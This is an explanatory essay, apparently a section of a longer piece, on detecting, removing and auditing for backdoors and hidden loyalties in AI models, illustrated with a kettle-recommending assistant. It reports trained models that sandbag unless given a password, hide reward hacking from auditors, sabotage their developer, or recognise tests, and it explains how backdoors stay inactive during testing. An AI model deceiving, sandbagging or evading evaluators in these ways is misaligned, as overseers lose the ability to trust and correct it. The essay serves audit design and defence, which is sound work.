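If a program can efficiently learn any function in a class from examples, a defender can use it to relearn and vote, so the class is also efficiently defendable. But some efficiently defendable classes can't be learned efficiently. Christiano and colleagues describe one made up of random functions that each differ from the others on about half of all inputs. Nobody could learn one of these functions efficiently, but an attacker could not swap one for another without changing about half the answers.

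They also found a defence for decision trees that is faster than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an answer. If all inputs are equally likely, only 1 in 2³⁰ reaches a given answer 30 questions deep. In a tree with 1,000 possible answers, a random input therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of going that deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs usually has to be that deep, so the defender only needs to count how many questions the tree asks about an input.

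This defence works because the tree's structure is easy to read. In Boolean circuits, which ARC describes as essentially as expressive as neural networks, an attacker can disguise the structure. If certain cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient defender can then do noticeably better than guessing, even though the trigger is still chosen at random.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

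*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender can sometimes correct a model's answers without knowing whether it has a backdoor, and compares this to washing your hands without checking for germs first. The paper lets the attacker choose the input but assumes that the attacker has no control over what the correct answers are.

Suppose that a kettle's correct score follows the linear rule

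score = 10 + 2 × speed + 3 × durability

with speed and durability each rated from 0 to 10. An Alder kettle rated (4, 2) should score 10 + 8 + 6 = 24, but a backdoor makes the model give it 90. The defender knows that the correct scores follow some linear rule, but not which one.

Instead of relying on the model's score for this kettle, the defender picks two other points on a straight line from it and asks the model to score those. If the farther point is at distance r and the nearer one at distance r′, the line leads back to

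estimate = (r × nearer score − r′ × farther score) / (r − r′)

The defender repeats this along other lines and takes the median:

| Farther point | Distance | Model's score | Nearer point | Distance | Model's score | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 6) | 5 | 30 | (2.5, 4) | 2.5 | 27 | 24 |
| (7, 6) | 5 | 42 | (5.5, 4) | 2.5 | 33 | 24 |
| (4, 8) | 6 | 42 | (4, 5) | 3 | 60 | 78 |

In the first row, the estimate is (5 × 27 − 2.5 × 30) / 2.5 = 24. In the last row, the attacker has also changed the score at (4, 5), which should be 33. The median is still 24, and the defender would use it whether the model's own score for the Alder kettle was 24 or 90.

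The real method chooses the points at random so that each one, taken separately, is equally likely to be anywhere in the permitted range. This matters because an attacker could corrupt every answer near the Alder kettle without much affecting the model's overall accuracy. The model must still be accurate at most points in the range, and the defender can check that with a small random sample.

The error grows with the number of ratings, although the number of questions the defender must ask does not. With n ratings, the basic method guarantees an answer within δ of the correct one only if the model is normally accurate to within δ/(20n). For a kettle with 1,000 ratings, guaranteeing an answer within one point requires a model that is normally accurate to within 0.00005 of a point.

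Goldwasser and colleagues also have methods for polynomials and some simple yes-or-no functions. None of this covers today's language models. The best answer to "Which kettle should I buy?" is not a known linear or polynomial function of the words in the question, and nobody knows how to choose random prompts that would each get an honest answer and together determine the right recommendation. When the correct answers have no structure, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that querying the suspect model is no better than collecting new examples and learning from scratch. They leave open whether wider families of real-world problems have enough structure for the method to work.

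### From the proofs to a real audit

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors, and they reasonably concluded that anyone using a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of one. Testing is still worthwhile because other backdoors are much easier to find, and practical scanners have already recovered triggers from many test models.

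An undetectable backdoor also has to be inactive on almost all ordinary inputs, since otherwise a test could count the unusual answers. Such a backdoor is useful to a controller who can supply the secret input, such as a borrower who makes a small change to a loan application. It is much less useful for steering millions of shoppers who don't know the secret. To influence them, the controller has to change answers to ordinary questions, and an auditor can measure those changes by comparing the answers with those of an honestly trained model.

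Whether a backdoor can be detected also depends on how it gets into the model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered attackers who teach a model a secret trigger rule only through the labels on its training examples. If the training works, the rule must be learnable from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could repeat the training and produce a model that recognises the trigger.

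Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the secret rule rose together when the rule was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was too hard to learn. However, Kaneko's defender starts with examples of the trigger, and a real auditor may have none. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly or manipulates the random numbers used in training. Both attacks usually require inside access, so a cryptographically hidden backdoor would point towards someone with control over training.

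That person may leave evidence outside the model that the proofs do not cover, such as payments, messages between conspirators or records of who had access to the training computers. Nate's alleged fraud, for example, came to light without anyone solving a hard mathematical problem.

Controlling the training process can also prevent some of these backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer could prove that it followed an agreed procedure. Records of the data and code would not be enough, because a trainer who controls the random numbers used in training can still hide a backdoor. The customer could supply those numbers, or several independent servers could generate them together, in which case only one server would need to be honest. Proving the whole computation would take the trainer considerably more work than just doing it. The method also assumes that the customer can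 specify how to train the model, but many customers hire an AI company because they can't do this.

ARC thinks information about how a model was trained might make detection feasible even in the worst case. In its example of an undetectable backdoor, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily spot the trigger. It is still an open question whether watching the training would reveal enough without the key.

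## How should an audit be run, and how sure can it be?

An auditor who can't rule out every backdoor can still find out how often a test catches the ones that researchers plant on purpose. The séance investigators had a similar problem, and their controls translate into a fairly concrete procedure. For a shopping assistant suspected of favouring Alder kettles, it might go like this:

1. The auditor chooses the questions, the computers and the dates, and records the hashes of the weights and the system prompt. If the provider asks for a special condition, as Palladino asked for her curtains, the auditor mentions it in the report.
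2. Before the first test, the auditor writes down what will count as a finding, for example that the assistant names Alder at least 20 percentage points more often than an equally popular brand. The record includes tests that find nothing.
3. A colleague mixes the suspect with clean models and test models, then removes the labels. The auditor's score on the other models shows how far to trust the verdict on the suspect, much as Davey's sham sittings showed how far to trust witnesses.
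4. Someone who has planted backdoors before tries to get one past the auditor.
5. The auditor replaces Alder with other brands in some questions, and doesn't tell the provider which brands are on the list.
6. Some questions go to the public service from ordinary customer accounts, without warning.
7. Software saves every prompt and answer, and someone with no stake in the result keeps a copy.

### Where the comparison with séances fails

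An auditor with a model's files can rerun a test with one detail changed, which psychical researchers could not do with the medium Eusapia Palladino. For example, the auditor can ask a question, then put it to a fresh copy of the model with only the brand name changed. If the auditor also fixes the model's random choices, almost nothing except the name can explain a different answer. The fresh copy has no memory of the first test, and the auditor can run a thousand copies at once.

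In other ways the auditor is worse off. Palladino had to free her foot while the investigators were in the room, so a man on the floor could catch her doing it. An engineer who planted a preference for Alder doesn't have to do anything during the audit, and may have left the company a year before it, so the auditor has no one to catch in the act.

Davey could also produce nothing when a sitter seemed too observant, and a backdoor can similarly stay inactive during tests. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two conditions at once, such as American-style computer code and the name of a particular company. If the company's name never comes up in the developer's own tests, the backdoor stays inactive, whether or not the model detects that it is being tested.

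### Can models recognise a test?

Many models can tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Their ROC-AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. However, a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, and may not act differently if it does.

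*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), written after a security incident during a UK government test, examined what models wrote in their reasoning during simulated tasks. In more than half of the samples, most of the models considered whether services such as GitHub were simulated. They often called the same service real in one part of a transcript and simulated in another. Such suspicions can distort a result, because a model may behave worse than it would in real use if it thinks nothing is at stake, or better if it recognises a test of its conduct.

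*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. It also cites research in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. An auditor should therefore report signs that a model recognised the test, but needn't discard every result that contains them.

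More realistic tests reduce the problem. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a method that criticises and rewrites each of the auditor's messages before the target receives it. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the audit looked more realistic than actual use in 26% of comparisons with this method, up from 10% without it. If the two were indistinguishable, the share would be about 50%.

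### Blind tests of human auditors

Researchers measure auditors' skill with blind auditing games, in which one team trains a model with a hidden behaviour and another investigates it without knowing what the behaviour is. Marks and colleagues ran an influential one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had learned to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in how its answers were graded during training, and they had trained it to conceal this. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four auditing teams found the objective.

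The teams' access varied. Lamerton and Roger report that sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, but that asking the model directly never worked with realistic access. The method of having the model write the user's messages also came from the game.

That game had no clean models, so it couldn't measure how often a team would wrongly flag one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included some. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. A red team, playing the attackers, fine-tuned five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were decoys that performed normally but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

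A blue team of three or four people had to pick out the sandbaggers. In the first phase they had 160 person-hours and could question the models, read transcripts and probe their activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and accused all three decoys, largely because their odd habits looked suspicious. In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models, but they still classified only two correctly, fewer than the two and a half they would have averaged by tossing a coin for each model.

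Fine-tuning was still useful, because training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance every time. It sometimes improved the decoys too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues say that one blue team and ten models, including those in an easier practice game, are too few to estimate error rates. But they consider the game representative of a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators, because the red team planted the behaviour on purpose.

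A human auditor did much better in a game at Anthropic. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign versions. Petri, the automated questioning tool, produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does similar work before real Claude releases then had two hours to classify the five models and got all five right.

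Petri's overall reports identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always mentioned the sabotage, but those mentions were lost when software combined thousands of summaries. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

These sabotaging models did little to conceal their goals. One wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was to sabotage Anthropic. Someone secretly working for Alder would presumably train a model that conceals its goal better, so Taylor and colleagues' game is probably a better guide to auditing a determined attacker's model.

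### Automated auditors

People can play a particular game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an AI agent that can start afresh each time. The agent solved Marks and colleagues' game in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early theory. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Success depended on interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and on searches of the training data. Anthropic had developed the agent on this same game, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

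*AuditBench* provides a wider range of models and shows that better tools don't always produce better audits. White-box tools raised the automated investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. In one case, features from a sparse autoencoder pointed to AI policy, and the investigator found a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. On models with the stronger training, the same kinds of tools lowered the average by between three and four percentage points.

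Sheshadri and colleagues found several reasons for this. The investigator left some tools unused. It never removed the chat format in two-thirds of the runs where it could have. It also misread good clues. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features about competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering the models towards honesty made the results worse, because they often reported faults they didn't have. Overall success fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

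Even these scores are generous, because one correct guess in ten counted as a success. In a real audit, a list of ten possible principals, nine of them innocent, would be of little use.

Some of the failures may be due to flaws in the test models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) first checked whether 13 *AuditBench* models behaved as described, using criteria registered in advance. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to trigger that behaviour, and clearly more often than an unmodified Qwen model. Only seven passed, and the paper's own detection method then worked on all of them.

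*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at ICML in 2026, compared *AuditBench* models with a reference model. One of its methods did substantially better than earlier ones on models trained on documents, but gave almost no improvement on models trained on example conversations. An auditor rarely knows which kind of training data a real attacker would have used.

### What does an alarm mean?

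Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is what a perfect test would do, but a much worse one could also have managed it by luck. If the false positive rate is f, the chance that 13 clean models all pass is (1 − f)¹³. This falls to 5% when

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

so the auditor can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 21%.

The meaning of an alarm also depends on how many models have backdoors in the first place. By Bayes' theorem,

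P(backdoor, given an alarm) = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

where d is the share of backdoored models that the test detects and b is the share of all models that have a backdoor. In its main test the scanner detected 36 of 41 models, or about 88%. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor of the same sort. If an auditor scanned 100,000 models, the results would be roughly:

| False positive rate | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Chance that a flagged model has a backdoor |
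|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 88 | 20,600 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 88 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 88 | 100 | 47% |

The top row is the worst case consistent with the results from the 13 clean models, and the real false-alarm rate may be far lower. But researchers would need about 3,000 clean models without a single alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. The models would also have to be varied, because 3,000 versions of one Llama model would provide little evidence about Qwen. Researchers would also have to be sure that the models were clean.

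An alarm is more likely to be correct if there was already a reason for suspicion. Suppose an employee has reported a colleague for tampering, and the auditor puts the chance of a backdoor at one in ten before the scan. Even with a false positive rate of 21%, an alarm would raise that chance to about 32%.

A second test can also help. If each of two tests detects 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models, and their mistakes are independent, then both will flag 77% of backdoored models and only 0.01% of clean ones. If one in 1,000 models has a backdoor, a model flagged by both tests would have about an 89% chance of being backdoored. But the mistakes may well not be independent. In Taylor and colleagues' game, the decoys' odd habits led to errors by both the people reading transcripts and the probes.

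With 88% detection and a false positive rate of 0.1%, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000. This assumes that real backdoors are like the 41 in the test, most of which the scanner's developers had planted. If half of real backdoors were of kinds the scanner can't detect, a clean result would lower the chance only to about 1 in 1,800.

### How long would a thorough search take?

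Suppose that a share p of ordinary prompts meets the condition for a hidden behaviour. The chance that at least one of n random prompts meets it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which reaches 95% when n is about 3/p. A condition met by 1 prompt in 100 therefore takes about 300 prompts, and one met by 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If the model acts on the condition only 70% of the time, as Lamerton and Roger's did, the second figure rises to about 43,000. Someone also has to notice the one odd answer among all the others.

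The auditor can save time by guessing who the principal might be and what might activate the loyalty. Testing 100 principals against 100 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, takes

100 × 100 × 20 = 200,000 conversations

or about 95 times as many as the transcripts in Treutlein and colleagues' game. This is a lot, but software can run the conversations in parallel. A shortlist of the 25 most likely principals would cut the number to 50,000, while 2,000 company insiders would take 4 million. The principals can serve as matched controls for one another, so these controls need no extra conversations.

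If the test wrongly flags 5% of pairs by chance, an audit of 10,000 pairs will produce about 500 false leads even when the model is clean. The auditor should therefore use the first round to choose candidates and then test the strongest ones in new conversations.

Twenty conversations per pair may also be too few. In the models that Lamerton and Roger trained on diluted data, the loyalty appeared in 3 of 300 Petri conversations. At that rate, it has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 20 conversations.

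### Who should do the audit?

The developer's own staff know the system best, but they may include the person who tampered with it. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise test attacks on AI companies. They base the idea on Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools and exposed serious weaknesses in military networks and critical infrastructure. They propose that intelligence agencies try to break into the systems used for training, and that private security firms separately try to poison a model from inside.

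The poisoning attempts would take place on isolated copies of the training systems. Banerjee and Aarne accept that this is less realistic, but an attack on a real training run could ruin it and waste millions of dollars. They suggest starting with one or two volunteers and possibly making the exercises compulsory by the third year for developers with large federal contracts.

They would classify the results so that attackers could not use them as a guide, and share anonymised lessons with other companies. This is sensible for security, but the public would have to trust the government's account of what happened. A customer in another country might reasonably consider the US government a possible hidden controller.

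Banerjee and Aarne also recommend government research programmes, a centre where developers and security agencies can share information about attacks, and voluntary security standards from NIST. The standards would have three levels. The lowest would protect against about ten skilled attackers with up to $1 million, and the highest against a state operation with 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion.

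Within companies, they want automated black-box and white-box tests on every saved version of a model during training. The tests would help with attribution as well as detection. If version 40 treats all kettles alike and version 41 prefers Alder, investigators can focus on whoever had access to the model between those versions.

*Frontier AI Auditing* favors private auditors, partly because governments may lack the necessary expertise and speed. To keep auditors independent, it proposes that they disclose financial ties, use standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also calls for new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine, and for a non-profit body to supervise them under government-approved standards.

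The AI models used for auditing need to be independent too. The investigator in *AuditBench* and the model that checked answers for Lamerton and Roger were both Claude models. If someone had given Claude a secret loyalty, it might overlook the same loyalty in another model. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government employees should use models from several developers to check one another's work, and auditors could do the same.

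### How much should auditors see?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that a model has far too many possible inputs for auditors to understand it fully through questioning alone, and that black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors. A developer who knows the questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. Deeper access would let auditors fine-tune the model and trace a problem to its source.

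*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access. This lets them test the actual system, works on any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more.

*AuditBench* gives this view some support, because its most successful tools needed no access to the models' internals. But none of its tools searched the training data, though such searches had been very useful to Anthropic's earlier agent. The case for deeper access is especially strong when auditors are looking for a hidden controller, because a model's answers alone can't show who planted a preference.

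Developers object that deeper access could expose trade secrets or let someone steal the weights. While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but they take the risk of leaks seriously and suggest an interface that lets auditors run any analysis on a model without copying its weights. Auditors could also work in a secure room or under legal agreements like those in other industries. Auditors using the interface would still have to check that it was connected to the right model.

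*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. The suspect model should not write the summaries.

Some secrecy also protects users. Banerjee and Aarne want companies to keep their data filters confidential, because an attacker who knows how a filter works can write text that gets through it. An auditor could test the filter on site and publish only the results.

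In practice, the developer often decides how much access an auditor gets. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that most outside assessments in early 2026 relied on public information and products. Companies that gave more access usually did so under individual contracts whose terms were rarely public, and they could influence the timing, scope and publication of the findings. The term "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice is open to widely different interpretations. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but a test for discrimination between groups of applicants would not normally look for a hidden party steering the tool.

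*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and only the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company itself. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now an outside audit can't rule out a hidden controller who runs the company or has its help.

Even a good audit can go out of date within days or weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that findings expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. Findings about the shopping assistant could expire as soon as the hash of the weights or of the system prompt changes.
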